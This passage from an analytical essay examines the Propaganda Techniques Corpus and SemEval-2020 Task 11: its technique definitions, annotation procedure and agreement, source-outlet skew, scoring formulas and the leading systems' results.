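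Miller's "and/or" allows for both at once, which a single either-or question does not. The guidelines give "either we go to war or we will perish" as an appeal to fear and note that it is also a black-and-white fallacy. To find both, an annotator has to go through the flowchart twice, answering the first question differently each time. The instructions allow several techniques in one fragment, but only about 1.8% of the annotations in the 2020 corpus involve an identical span with more than one technique.

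Other techniques fit neither side of the question well. Repeating something or doubting a politician's word is not a fallacy and need not be emotional. *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a paper from one of the competing teams, counts only six of the techniques as connected with emotion by definition. The flowchart was a practical aid that probably saved time, but it should not be read as a theory of how the techniques are related.

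Chen and Dhingra tested whether the order of the questions could also help a program. They drew a simplified tree with seven questions leading to the fourteen labels of 2020, and trained a classifier to answer the questions and name the technique. Its F1 rose from 72.10 to 72.59, a gain smaller than the variation between rounds of testing. When they placed the techniques on the tree at random, F1 fell to 69.54. The real tree evidently groups passages that have something in common, but it added very little to what the program had already learned from thousands of labelled passages.

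### Judging from the text alone

The selection rule exists in two versions. The 2019 paper limits the list to techniques that annotators can identify without retrieving information from outside the article. QCRI's project page describes techniques that a person can spot "just by reading the article, without resorting to external knowledge". This version is much harder to satisfy because it also excludes what the annotator already knows. For instance, a standard example of causal oversimplification is the claim that the Second World War would never have happened if France had not declared war on Germany. An annotator can see what is wrong with this claim without looking anything up, but only because she already knows some history.

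The next table sorts the definitions by what a judge mainly has to know, which shows how far the rule holds. Several techniques could go in more than one row, so the shares are rough.

| What the judge must know | Techniques | Marks in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Appeal to fear, flag-waving, slogans, thought-terminating clichés, bandwagon, doubt | 1,543 | 21% |
| The whole article | Repetition, appeal to authority, whataboutism, red herring, straw man | 1,075 | 14% |
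| Facts about the world | Exaggeration, causal oversimplification, black-and-white fallacy | 938 | 13% |
| The audience or the author's purpose | Loaded language, name calling, reductio ad Hitlerum, obfuscation | 3,924 | 52% |

Slogans come closest to satisfying the strict version of the rule, because a brief, striking phrase looks like a slogan in any context. Clichés are harder to identify from the words alone. "It doesn't matter" can shut down a debate, but it is also a good answer to someone asking which of two trains to take. One cliché in the corpus reads "I do not really see any problems there. Marx is the President". This is presumably Reinhard Marx, who led the German bishops' conference at the time, since another passage from the same article concerns a cardinal's views on blessing gay unions. A reader who saw only the snippet might think of Karl Marx instead.

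Techniques in the second row can satisfy the rule if the annotator reads the entire article, since nobody can identify a repetition without having seen the other instance. The competing systems also had trouble with this. Da San Martino and colleagues report that one team counted how often each fragment occurred in the article because its language model could not handle distant context, and that another built a separate component to compare fragments with the surrounding text.

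To identify a straw man, an annotator needs to know the opponent's original claim. In the corpus example, a man called Allen advises people to take something seriously, "but with a large grain of salt", and the writer explains that this is a nuanced way of saying "Don't believe it". The annotator can compare the two because the article quotes Allen. If it had given only the writer's version, the annotator would have had to look up what Allen said. Card stacking was left off the list because it requires this kind of research.

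The definitions in the third row refer explicitly to the facts. Exaggeration and minimization mean making something seem bigger or smaller "than it actually is". Sometimes nobody needs to check the facts, as with the Manchin article's line about Trump killing his grandma. But the 2020 paper illustrates minimization with a headline in which Trump describes the coronavirus risk to Americans as "very low". Whether that was minimization depends on how high the risk was, which is a question for epidemiologists. The articles in the corpus end in early 2019, so the annotators never had to decide this case, but the organisers chose it as a clear example. Only someone who was there could judge another example in the guidelines, "I was not fighting with her; we were just playing".

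The black-and-white fallacy has the same difficulty, since its definition applies only "when in fact more possibilities exist". "There is no alternative to war" is a fallacy only if there is an alternative, and a government whose country is already under invasion may be telling the truth when it says this.

These three techniques therefore need the same sort of outside knowledge as card stacking. The important difference may be practical, in that an annotator can doubt and mark an exaggerated claim but has no words to select when something is omitted. That is a better reason for leaving card stacking out of a span-based scheme than the one the researchers gave.

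More than half of the marks belong to techniques whose definitions mention the audience or the writer's purpose. Name calling means using a label that "the target audience" fears, hates or loves. In the corpus, annotators marked "lefties" as name calling in a passage about somebody dismissing protesters, but a socialist weekly might use the same word as a friendly self-description. Reductio ad Hitlerum depends on which groups the readers hate, so the guidelines' example, "Only one kind of person can think in that way: a communist", would not qualify in a communist newspaper. Obfuscation has to be deliberate, so a confusing sentence doesn't count if its writer was just muddled, even though a devious writer could have produced the same one.

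The annotators presumably judged how a phrase would strike an ordinary reader, which is a workable substitute for judging its purpose. Some evidence suggests that asking about purpose directly makes the job harder. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five annotators wrote down, in their own words, the intent behind 300 tweets from the start of the Russian war on Ukraine. The researchers turned these descriptions into seventeen labels, such as shifting blame. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.31 for these labels and 0.59 for an existing scheme based on techniques. The annotators often disagreed because several intentions were plausible at once. The technique scheme came from a project in which a language model proposed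 labels for people to check, which may have raised its score. Still, the comparison supports the decision to stay close to the wording, although the 2019 definitions did not fully follow it.

### Close calls

The two most common labels, loaded language and name calling, are also the hardest to tell apart. In the Manchin article, "babies" is name calling because it labels the Democrats, while "stupid and petty" is only loaded language because it describes how "things" have become in Washington. If the writer had called the Democrats stupid and petty, both definitions would have fitted. Nearly every insulting name also has strong emotional implications, and the written definitions contain no rule for choosing between the two labels.

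Da San Martino and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a future scoring method might treat confusing these two techniques as a smaller mistake than confusing loaded language with reductio ad Hitlerum. The confusion hardly matters to a reader who only wants to find the emotive words, but it matters more to somebody counting personal attacks. Neither definition makes an exception for accuracy, so "massacre" can count as loaded language because of its strong emotional implications, even when it correctly describes what happened.

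Doubt has the shortest and most permissive definition of the eighteen techniques: "Questioning the credibility of someone or something." The questioning does not have to be unfair or unsupported. In the guidelines' example, a candidate asks of his opponent, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" If the opponent has never held office, voters may want to ask the same thing. A reporter who points out that a minister's figures contradict the ministry's own accounts is also questioning somebody's credibility, so her sentence fits the definition too. The annotators applied the label 562 times, to passages that were on average slightly longer than a sentence. To distinguish insinuation from scrutiny, they would have needed to know whether the writer had grounds for the doubt, which the definition does not require them to check.

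Appeal to authority applies only when the authority's word is the sole support for a claim. The guidelines' example is an argument that evolution is true because the biologist Richard Dawkins says so. According to the guidelines, Dawkins knows the subject, but the evidence is what makes the theory true. They also describe deferring to an authority as reasonable when the claim has other support.

That standard is demanding for a newspaper. A report on an earthquake will quote a seismologist on the chance of aftershocks without printing her data, which most readers could not use. Taken literally, the definition would cover a large share of the attributed statements in ordinary news. The annotators found only 169 cases in 451 articles, which suggests that they applied a narrower rule than the written one, perhaps marking only passages where they felt the writer relied too heavily on a source's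 title.

The corpus example of appeal to authority quotes a priest who had served as first counsellor at the Vatican's embassy in Washington and who confirmed that "Viganò said the truth". If he witnessed the events in question, his word is itself evidence. The label still groups him with Serena Williams on foreign policy, who is neither a witness nor an expert.

The examples of Bandwagon also don't fully match its definition. One example in the guidelines, "90% of citizens support our initiative. You should.", uses the number as a reason for the reader to support the initiative. In the other, a question about whether the reader would vote for Clinton is followed by the statement that 57% say yes. Because it doesn't add that the reader should too, this is an ordinary way to report an opinion poll.

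### From eighteen to fourteen

The organisers of the 2020 competition reduced the list after the annotators had finished, because some techniques were too rare for a program to learn from. Straw man, for example, had only 15 instances to divide between training and testing. The organisers decided to "get rid of the four rarest techniques", which were straw man, bandwagon, obfuscation and red herring. They merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism, and bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum. Obfuscation and bandwagon had 17 instances each, but the organisers dropped obfuscation because they could not easily merge it with another technique.

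The mergers only partly solved the problem of rarity. In Chen and Dhingra's count of the competition's training and development articles, the label that combines whataboutism, straw man and red herring has 136 instances, and the one that combines bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum has 77, still the fewest of the fourteen. The combined labels are also uneven. In the 2019 counts, four out of five instances of "bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum" are reductio ad Hitlerum, and only about one in nine instances of the three-part label is a straw man. A program could therefore score fairly well on either label without learning to recognize bandwagon or straw man.

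The organisers justified combining whataboutism, straw man and red herring into one label by arguing that all three divert attention to an irrelevant topic. This is the definition of a red herring, but it does not describe a straw man very well. In the guidelines' example, Mike tells Zebedee that he believes in no gods, and Zebedee replies that Mike must think the universe created itself. They are still talking about God, but Zebedee has got Mike's position wrong, and Mike can answer him by repeating what he said. The other two techniques call for different replies. Someone faced with a red herring has to show that the new material is irrelevant, while someone accused of hypocrisy may have to admit it and explain why the argument still stands.

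A charge of hypocrisy can also be relevant. The corpus example of whataboutism mentions that Trump, who was "beating the war drums" over North Korea, had avoided military service. This has no bearing on whether a war would be wise, but it may affect how far to trust the man proposing it. Whether something is a red herring also depends on the question. The grief of victims' families, for example, is relevant to whether the state should impose the death penalty but not to whether the penalty deters murder.

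Bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum are said to be alike because both point to what is popular or unpopular. But bandwagon recommends an idea because many people support it, while reductio ad Hitlerum discredits an idea because of who supports it, however many they are. The corpus example of reductio ad Hitlerum calls much of the mainstream press "Vichy journalism", comparing it with the French government that collaborated with the Nazis. The comparison does not concern how many people like either of them. A later list for Slavic languages, *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, separates the two techniques, with appeal to popularity among the ways of justifying a claim and guilt by association among the attacks on reputation.

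The fourteen-label version has nonetheless been in use for years. Stähelin and colleagues describe the 2019 scheme as the standard ever since, with few revisions, one of which was the reduction to fourteen labels. The annotators had treated misquoting an opponent, changing the subject and accusing someone of hypocrisy as separate techniques. A system trained on the fourteen labels gives all three the same label, so a reader checking its output must first work out which one it is supposed to have found.

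## How annotators applied the definitions

The definitions leave much to the annotators' judgment. Six professionals from A Data Pro, a company in Sofia, annotated the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, and most of the text they read came from a small group of American websites.

### The articles

QCRI took the 451 articles in the 2019 version from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated propagandistic and 36 others. The 36 supplied only 79 articles, about two each. Articles from the 13 were also longer (973 words on average, against 635), so they make up about 88% of the text. All the articles date from between mid-2017 and early 2019. The published outlet counts differ slightly. The main 2019 paper gives a total of 48, perhaps because The Remnant is on the list twice, as a magazine and as a website. Da San Martino and colleagues' paper on that year's competition gives 36 propagandistic outlets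 and 12 others, apparently with the two figures swapped.

Freedom Outpost, a hard-right political site, supplied 133 articles, more than a third of the 372 from the propagandistic group. Another 56 came from Frontpage Magazine, a conservative publication that often writes about Islam and the left, and 55 from shtfplan.com, a site for survivalists. Smaller sources include the libertarian Lew Rockwell (26), the anti-immigration site VDARE (20), Personal Liberty (18), and The Remnant, a traditionalist Catholic newspaper hostile to Pope Francis (33 under its two names). None of the larger sources is on the left, and none of the 13 is a state broadcaster. The corpus is therefore a good sample of how one part of the American right wrote during the first half of Trump's first term, but not of propaganda in general. Four of the twenty snippets that Da San Martino and colleagues print to illustrate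 the techniques come from a single article about a quarrel in the Vatican.

For SemEval-2020, the organisers kept nearly all of these articles and added 90 new ones from the same sources as a test set. The training set has 371 articles with 6,128 marked spans, the development set has 75 articles with 1,063 spans, and the test set has 1,790 spans. The full dataset has 8,981 spans in 536 articles.

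### Two readings and a meeting

The researchers had two reasons for not using crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They had seen bias in their preliminary trials, though they published no figures, so it is hard to say how strong it was. Learning eighteen techniques also takes a long time, and crowd workers rarely stay with one task that long.

In a pilot, four professional annotators independently marked the same six articles. Their marks matched so poorly that the researchers added a second stage in which annotators met with a consolidator. The researchers formed two teams, each with two annotators and a consolidator, and gave each team about 220 articles. The annotators worked in a web tool called Anafora. At the meetings, they paid particular attention to marks that only one annotator had made and marks whose boundaries or labels differed.

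The written instructions told annotators to mark short spans, set aside their personal feelings, and look for techniques rather than judge the message. They did not cover what to do if an annotator was still unsure about a passage after reading the definitions and examples.

After the first annotation, at least three experts who had taken no part in it reviewed each of the 90 articles in the 2020 test set, discussed it until they agreed, and adjusted spans and labels. Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) describe no such check for the training and development articles, so systems are trained and tested on labels produced by somewhat different procedures.

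### How far the annotators agreed

Measuring agreement is awkward when people choose both the passage and the label. Two annotators may mark overlapping passages, or one may mark three where the other marks none. The researchers used gamma, a measure that Yann Mathet and two colleagues published in 2015 for this kind of task. It pairs up the two annotators' marks as favourably as possible, adds up what remains of their differences, and compares the result with what random marking would give:

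gamma = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

A score of 1 means identical annotation and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose Anna and Ben read the opening of the Manchin article, and for now only the positions of their marks count. Anna marks "babies" and "stupid and petty". Ben marks "babies", "stupid" and "killed his grandma". The two marks on "babies" are identical, so their penalty is 0. "Stupid and petty" and "stupid" start at the same character but end ten characters apart. Gamma divides this difference by their combined length of 22 characters and squares the result, so the penalty is (10/22)², or 0.21. Ben's last mark matches none of Anna's, so its penalty is 1. The total of 1.21, divided by the average number of marks per person (2.5), gives an observed disorder of 0.48. A program then places marks in the text at random many times to find the expected disorder. If that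 is 1.8, gamma is 1 − 0.48/1.8, or 0.73.

Gamma therefore falls only a little when annotators mark slightly different boundaries, but much more when one of them misses a mark. If Anna had marked only "babies", two of Ben's three marks would have had no partner, and gamma would have dropped to 0.44 with the same expected disorder. The real annotators agreed less than that, with a gamma of 0.34 in the pilot and 0.30 and 0.34 for the two teams on the full corpus.

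The next table gives the full figures, with the four annotators listed as A to D. The number in brackets is gamma when both the label and the position have to match. The last column shows what share of the spans marked by that annotator but not by their partner were included in the gold annotations.

| Annotator | Team | Agreement with partner | Agreement with gold labels | Solo marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
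| A | 1 | 0.30 (0.24) | 0.58 (0.54) | 70% |
| B | 1 | 0.30 (0.24) | 0.74 (0.72) | 48% |
| C | 2 | 0.34 (0.28) | 0.76 (0.74) | 57% |
| D | 2 | 0.34 (0.28) | 0.42 (0.39) | 31% |

Da San Martino and colleagues call the agreement between partners relatively low, and add that gamma is a pessimistic measure. Their 2020 paper reports only the agreement between individual annotators and the gold labels, which averages 0.6. Because the annotators helped to decide the gold labels, largely by arguing for their own marks, this figure shows how much of each person's first attempt was kept after the meeting. The better figure for how often two people independently see the same thing is about 0.3. Later projects have reported values similar to 0.6 for the easier comparison, between individual annotators and consolidated labels. *ProBel* (2026), which presents an Arabic and English corpus with 23 techniques,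 reports 0.546 and 0.535.

Agreement, measured by gamma, falls only a little when labels are also counted, from 0.30 to 0.24 in one team and from 0.34 to 0.28 in the other. The researchers concluded that annotators seldom gave the same passage different labels, and that usually one had marked something the other had not. This is broadly right, but the small drop somewhat overstates how well they agreed on labels, because labels can conflict only where both annotators marked a passage, and with agreement this low there were not many such passages.

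### Missed, or judged differently?

In the first stage, the annotators made 11,122 marks that their partner had not made, of which 5,921 (53%) were kept after the meetings. The corpus has 7,485 gold spans. If these counts are directly comparable, 79% of the gold spans were first marked by only one annotator, and both annotators independently found only the other 1,564.

The division is unreliable because the two counts may not have the same basis. In the earlier example, Anna marked "stupid and petty" and Ben marked "stupid". A strict count would treat these as two spans, each marked by only one annotator. The meeting would keep one version, so the statistics would show 50% retention for a passage both people had noticed. A lenient count would treat the pair as agreement and leave it out of the 11,122. The paper does not specify how near matches were counted, or whether a mark counted as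 kept when the meeting moved its boundaries. The 79% could therefore be much too high. However, gamma gives credit for near matches and was still only about 0.3, so a large share of the gold labels must have started with one person, though the exact share can't be determined.

Da San Martino and colleagues think the other annotator simply missed these passages. When that annotator saw the mark in the meeting, the team accepted it about half the time, as one would expect if the annotator had overlooked it. Annotators probably also missed many passages because they were looking for eighteen techniques and working quickly. The whole corpus took 395 working hours, or about 53 minutes per article. If this includes the meetings, that time covered two separate readings and a discussion among three people, for articles that averaged 914 words and ended up with about 17 gold spans each.

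The training and development sets have about 18 spans per thousand tokens (words and punctuation marks), calculated from the published span counts and article lengths. The test set, the only part with the extra expert pass, has almost 27. The new test articles may have used the techniques more often, although they came from the same outlets. But if the experts caused most of the difference, a careful second look at the training articles might have added thousands of spans.

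The meetings threw out 5,201 marks that only one annotator had made. Some of these may be leftover boundary variants, like Ben's "stupid". In the other cases, one trained professional thought a passage used a technique and the team decided that it did not. These disagreements came from different thresholds for what counted as a technique, not from anyone overlooking a passage.

Annotator A's solo marks were kept 70% of the time and B's only 48%, yet B agreed better with the gold labels. The most likely explanation is that A marked sparingly and was usually right, while B marked freely, lost about half of the extra marks in the meeting, and still covered more of the final list. Both are sensible ways to follow the instructions. The definition of loaded language requires "strong emotional implications" but doesn't specify how strong. Its printed example comes from a sentence about somebody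 "forced to act by a worldwide storm of outrage", which a strict reader could reasonably pass over as a stock newspaper phrase.

Accepting a label in a meeting is also weaker evidence than it seems that an annotator had missed the phrase. An annotator who had read "storm of outrage" and chosen not to label it might well agree to the label when a colleague argues that "outrage" is emotional, particularly if a senior person is present. The record would look the same as if the annotator had missed the phrase.

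Researchers in neighbouring fields have found ways to separate annotators' errors from legitimate differences in interpretation. For *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in online arguments, seven annotators decided whether comments contained a story, and their agreement was only fair (0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure). The researchers ranked the annotators by how often each said yes and concluded that some consistently had a broader idea of a story than others, a pattern that random slips would not produce. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how readers connect one sentence with the next, examined disagreements by hand to estimate how many were of each kind.

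Outsiders cannot easily do either with the PTC. The public dataset that Da San Martino and colleagues released has the articles and the gold labels for the training set, but not each annotator's first-stage marks. Judging by the published figures, both explanations seem to apply to many spans, but they call for different remedies. More readers or more time would recover what people overlooked, but would not settle how emotional a phrase must be to count, and an added reader might just apply another standard.

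A rule for doubtful cases would help annotators apply the same standard. In *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, the guidelines for a later European project, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) told annotators to take a "conservative approach" and leave a passage unmarked if they had doubts. Under such a rule, B would presumably have marked less, and the two partners' annotations would have been closer. The rule still depends on how readily a person feels doubt, and it makes omissions more likely, but at least everyone errs in the same direction. The guidelines also limited loaded language to words that each add emotional weight, so in "Russian invasion of Ukraine" annotators were to mark only the first two words.

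### Whose technique is it?

One of the corpus examples of a slogan is "BUILD THE WALL!", followed by the words "Trump tweeted". Trump was using the slogan to persuade, but the article is reporting that he did. Annotators attach the technique's label to a stretch of the article, and neither the file format nor the written instructions distinguish the writer's own words from quoted ones.

At least five of the twenty printed examples consist of words that the article attributes to somebody else. The bandwagon example comes from a tweet, the black-and-white fallacy is a quotation from Pope Francis, and a flag-waving example is signed by Trump. In the repetition example, the marked word is "Satan", from an article reporting that Louis Farrakhan repeatedly uses that name for Jews. The writer seems to be exposing Farrakhan's rhetoric, but the annotators still labelled the word as repetition.

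Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who shouts "Build the wall!" at a rally uses the slogan, and a reporter who writes down what the crowd shouted mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how software that misses this difference can classify people's posts as harmful when they quote hate speech or misinformation to rebut it. The distinction is hard to detect in online posts because they often lack quotation marks. Newspapers nearly always print them, so the PTC annotators could have recorded the distinction with little extra effort.

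Quotations can still be worth marking, because a slogan may influence readers whoever is credited with it. Choosing quotations is also one of the main ways a partisan writer can persuade while appearing only to report. A site that quotes "BUILD THE WALL!" with approval every day is spreading the slogan. Appeal to authority depends on quotation. When the Vatican article cites a former diplomat's word that "Viganò said the truth", the writer turns the diplomat's testimony into an argument.

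But under the same practice, a wire-service report quoting the same tweet would receive the same label, and so would a column that quoted it to denounce the wall. The annotation does not record whether the article endorses, reports or attacks the slogan, which depends on the surrounding sentences. This matters little to a researcher studying which slogans circulate in the news, but it is a serious problem for anyone who holds a newspaper responsible for the number of labeled spans in an article. Thorough coverage that quoted a demagogue's slogans would score worse than a summary that left them out.

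The European guidelines address quotation only when annotators sort whole articles into genres. An article that reports what a single politician said in an interview counts as opinion, while one that surveys many speakers without adding the writer's own view counts as reporting. Piskorski and colleagues give no equivalent rule for marking techniques, and their examples of appeal to time include a Polish report of what Greta Thunberg told a rally in Glasgow and a French report of what Boris Johnson and Emmanuel Macron had agreed about a war. A second field for each span, naming the speaker and noting whether the writer endorses the words, would resolve most of these cases but would also add another judgement for annotators to disagree about.

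### The annotators' own politics

The researchers did not report the six professionals' political views or test whether those views affected their marks less than ordinary readers' views would have. Choosing a company in Sofia may have helped, since its staff had less at stake in American party politics than most Americans do. But they may also have been less sensitive than Americans to what a word like "lefties" conveys.

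Research on a related task suggests that annotators' political loyalties may affect their labels. *EVINCE* (2024), a paper on using language models to reduce bias, describes a 2016 American study in which 749 people who identified as Republicans or Democrats judged the slant of news articles. Republicans often found coverage of Republican scandals negatively biased, while Democrats considered the same kind of coverage neutral. Loyalty probably has less effect on labels for slogans or repetition, because the technique definitions are more specific than a judgment about a whole article's slant. It is more likely to affect labels for doubt and exaggeration, because a reader who thinks a politician is dishonest will tend to regard an attack on his honesty as a plain description.

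Project designers have tried several ways to limit annotators' bias. For *In Plain Sight* (2019), a corpus of biased passages in American news, annotators read three reports of the same event from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post* without knowing which was which. Before reading, they rated their feelings about the main people involved on a five-point scale. Two annotators worked separately and then discussed their differences, which the researchers found helped them re-examine the articles more neutrally. They still disagreed about whether some details were relevant background or attempts to slant the story. This disagreement again seems to reflect an unclear threshold for bias more than political differences.

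Another precaution is to recruit annotators with different views, so that one outlook doesn't determine all the labels. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) chose nine annotators of varied ideological stances for its corpus of Indian news, which has 3,922 spans and 20 techniques. But their training also included repeated meetings to compare annotations and refine the guidelines until agreement was satisfactory, and such a process can remove political differences or merely hide them.

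Measuring the effect requires keeping each annotator's labels and knowing something about the annotator. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a Dutch dataset on partisan news, asked annotators about their politics, and nearly half placed themselves on the left and only about a fifth on the right. The paper compares the groups' ratings but leaves open how to correct for the imbalance. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) uses a more systematic design, in which 400 crowd workers judged whether statements agreed or disagreed with a position on climate change. A statistical model estimates each statement's stance and each worker's bias together, and relates the bias to characteristics such as age and party. The same method could be applied to technique spans. Some differences would probably remain however good the guidelines were. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) treats disagreement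 that follows partisanship, race or gender as a real difference in evaluation, and recommends that models learn the whole range of answers instead of one agreed label.

The choice of outlets in the PTC makes the question harder to answer. The propagandistic sources lean heavily to the right, so an annotator who disliked the American right and one who applied the definitions fairly could have marked the Manchin article, and hundreds like it, in much the same way. Telling them apart would require comparable articles from the left, marked by people from both the left and the right who did not meet to reconcile their answers first.

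## How systems are scored and what they achieved in 2020

A scoring program compares a system's output with the gold labels. It treats all the gold labels as correct, including the many that only one annotator had marked before the meeting. In span identification, the boundaries of a system's passages often differ slightly from those of the gold passages, so the organisers had to decide how much credit to give a close match.

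### Credit for near misses

In 2019, Da San Martino and colleagues scored systems by the character, so that a span that partly matched the correct one earned partial credit. They adapted the measure from plagiarism detection, where copied passages also vary widely in length. In related tasks, such as finding the names of people and places, researchers often count an answer as right only if its boundaries and label are both exact. Da San Martino's team rejected this rule because their spans range from single words to more than a sentence, and a system that marks an appeal to fear as starting one word late has still found it.

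Let S be the set of predicted spans and T the set of gold spans. For one predicted span s and one gold span t, |s ∩ t| is the number of characters they share, and |s| and |t| are their lengths. |S| and |T| are the numbers of spans in each set. The 2019 formulas, without the labels, are:

Precision = (1 / |S|) × Σ |s ∩ t| / |s|

Recall = (1 / |T|) × Σ |s ∩ t| / |t|

Each sum runs over all pairs of a predicted and a gold span. Precision is therefore the average share of a predicted span that overlaps gold spans, and recall is the average share of a gold span that predicted spans cover. F1 is their harmonic mean. In the full task, where the system must also name the technique, a pair counts only if the labels match.

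The gold span "stupid and petty" in the Manchin article has 16 characters. If a system marks only "stupid", its precision is 1 and its recall is 6/16, or 0.38. If it marks "how stupid and petty things", its recall is 1 and its precision is 16/27, or 0.59. Every span has the same weight whatever its length, so "babies" counts as much as an appeal to authority that fills a whole sentence.

A system can inflate its precision under this formula by splitting the passages it is surest of into smaller ones. If it correctly marks "stupid and petty" and also marks one passage that isn't in the gold labels, its precision is 1/2. If it marks "stupid" and "petty" separately instead, two of its three predictions are right and precision rises to 2/3. Recall falls, however, because the system no longer covers "and".

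The scoring program merges overlapping spans before it scores them. In QCRI's gold file for the article, "killed his grandma" lies inside a longer span labeled as exaggeration, so merging leaves one span of 46 characters. A system that marks just the 18 characters of "killed his grandma" gets a recall of 0.39 for that span, even though its boundaries exactly match an annotation. Merging reduced the 1,790 annotations in the test set to 1,405 spans.

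The 2020 paper prints the formulas with the two lengths swapped, so that the gold span's length is under the overlap in precision and the predicted span's length is under it in recall. To see the difference, take a system that makes a single prediction of 40 characters, covering two separate gold spans of 10 characters each:

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | (10/40 + 10/40) / 1 = 0.5 | (10/10 + 10/10) / 2 = 1 |
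| 2020, as printed | (10/10 + 10/10) / 1 = 2 | (10/40 + 10/40) / 2 = 0.25 |

The 2019 result makes sense, since half of the marked text is gold and the system has found all of the gold text. A precision of 2 is impossible, and the 2020 paper explains that merging is meant to keep both numbers at or below 1, so its formula almost certainly contains a printing error. *Evaluation of Propaganda Detection Tasks*, a technical note for the 2020 competition by Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, gives the 2019 version. The documentation of the released scoring programs, *Scorers for the Propaganda Techniques Corpus*, refers readers to that note. It also prints a sample run with two predictions and four gold spans, in which the program divides the precision total by two and the recall total by four. This is consistent with the note, but the printout doesn't show which lengths go into those totals,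 so it can't confirm the 2019 version by itself.

### Scoring the names

The organisers released the test files for the two subtasks one after the other because the input for technique classification contains the gold spans, which are the answers to span identification. When annotators gave a passage two labels, the classification file lists it twice, and the scorer matches the system's two answers to the gold labels in whichever order gives the higher score.

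The official measure is micro-averaged F1, which is calculated over all the passages pooled together. Each passage gets exactly one answer, so every mistake counts once against precision, as a label wrongly given, and once against recall, as a label missed. Precision, recall and F1 therefore all equal accuracy, the percentage of passages the system labelled correctly.

A macro average instead calculates F1 for each label and takes the mean. Suppose that out of ten passages, six are loaded language, three are name calling and one is a slogan. A system labels the first nine correctly but labels the slogan as loaded language. Its micro F1 is 90%. Its F1 is 92% for loaded language, 100% for name calling and 0% for slogans, so its macro average is only 64%.

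The real label counts are nearly as lopsided. Excluding obfuscation, which the organisers dropped, the 2019 corpus has 7,468 annotations, and 3,841 of them are loaded language or name calling. A system that labelled all of these correctly but labelled every instance of the other twelve techniques "loaded language" would have a micro F1 of 51% and a macro average of 11%.

The 2020 ranking depended on which average was used. Team NoPropaganda came fourth with a micro average of 59.83, although it scored zero on both of the merged labels, and Team JUST came fifteenth with 55.36. Averaging the per-technique scores published by Da San Martino and colleagues reverses their order, with 40.8 for JUST and 37.2 for NoPropaganda. The micro average is useful to someone who wants to know how many labels in an article to trust, but anyone trying to catch straw men needs the score for that label.

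### The results

Poor results on the joint task in 2019 persuaded the organisers to let researchers work on one difficulty at a time. That year's winning team, newspeak, had an F1 of 24.88. It used BERT, a language model from Google, to sort every word into one of the eighteen techniques or none. Da San Martino and colleagues report that showing the model extra copies of examples of the rare techniques was crucial. The fourth-placed team scored only 14.53, and the best score at the datathon in January 2019 was lower still, at 10.43.

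After the 2020 competition they discovered a bug in their evaluation program. The paper's main tables still show the original scores, but an appendix has the corrected ones and asks readers to use those. The rankings barely changed. These are the corrected test scores of the three leading teams, which were the same three in both subtasks:

| System | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Technique F1 |
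|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | 55.76 | 48.27 | 51.74 | 63.13 |
| ApplicaAI | 59.33 | 43.02 | 49.88 | 63.74 |
| aschern | 52.57 | 46.93 | 49.59 | 63.30 |
| Organisers' baseline | 13.04 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 25.20 |

The 2020 scores predate researchers' use of the definitions as instructions for large language models. All ten of the best span systems used a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. The teams took transformers that developers had already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on the labelled articles. One team, UTMN, avoided neural networks to save computing power and scored 37.71 on spans.

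Hitachi's winning system came from the company's research group in Tokyo. Morio, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, compared six pre-trained language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and found that each had characteristic strengths. Their system works in several steps:

1. A language model turns each word of the text into a list of numbers.
2. The system adds information on the word's part of speech and on whether it belongs to a name.
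3. A second network reads the sequence in both directions and gives each word a tag: B where a span begins, I inside a span and O outside. In "how stupid and petty things", the right tags are O, B, I, I, O.
4. A final layer, called a conditional random field, considers the tags as a sequence and makes them more consistent, for example by avoiding an I directly after an O.
5. The team repeats all this with each of the six language models and combines the results.

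Hitachi also trained the network to label the technique of each word and to detect whether each sentence contained any technique, so that it learned from more than the span boundaries. For technique classification, Hitachi again combined six models but represented each passage by its first word, its last word and a summary of the whole, together with the sentence it came from.

ApplicaAI used only one language model, RoBERTa, with a conditional random field on top. Its main idea was to generate more training data. The team trained the system on the gold labels, ran it on 500,000 unlabelled sentences and treated its output as additional "silver" labels. It then retrained the system on both sets and repeated the process. For technique classification, the team used its span system to find new passages in unlabelled text and a preliminary classifier to label the technique in each. The final classifier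 combined models trained on the original corpus, a reweighted version of it and the silver data, and it received each passage with the surrounding text.

Silver labels contain no new human judgment. They can give a system examples of the same techniques in more varied wording than the 371 training articles provide, but they repeat the first version's mistakes.

The top two systems evidently found different spans. Da San Martino and colleagues got a higher F1 than the winner's by counting a character as marked if either system had marked it. Counting only characters that both had marked raised precision to 66.95 but lost many spans.

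All three leading teams also had higher precision and lower recall on the test set than on the development set. Hitachi's precision rose from 42.26 to 55.76, and its recall fell from 61.56 to 48.27. The development figures predate the bug fix, but the fix changed Hitachi's test figures by less than a point. The extra expert review of the test articles is a likely reason for the shift. If the reviewers added spans that the first annotators would have missed, a system that had learned to mark as sparingly as those annotators would miss them too, which lowers recall, but more of the spans it did mark would be correct, which raises precision. The teams may also have tuned their systems too closely to the development set, so the shift is only indirect evidence of the review's effect.

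### Which subtask was harder?

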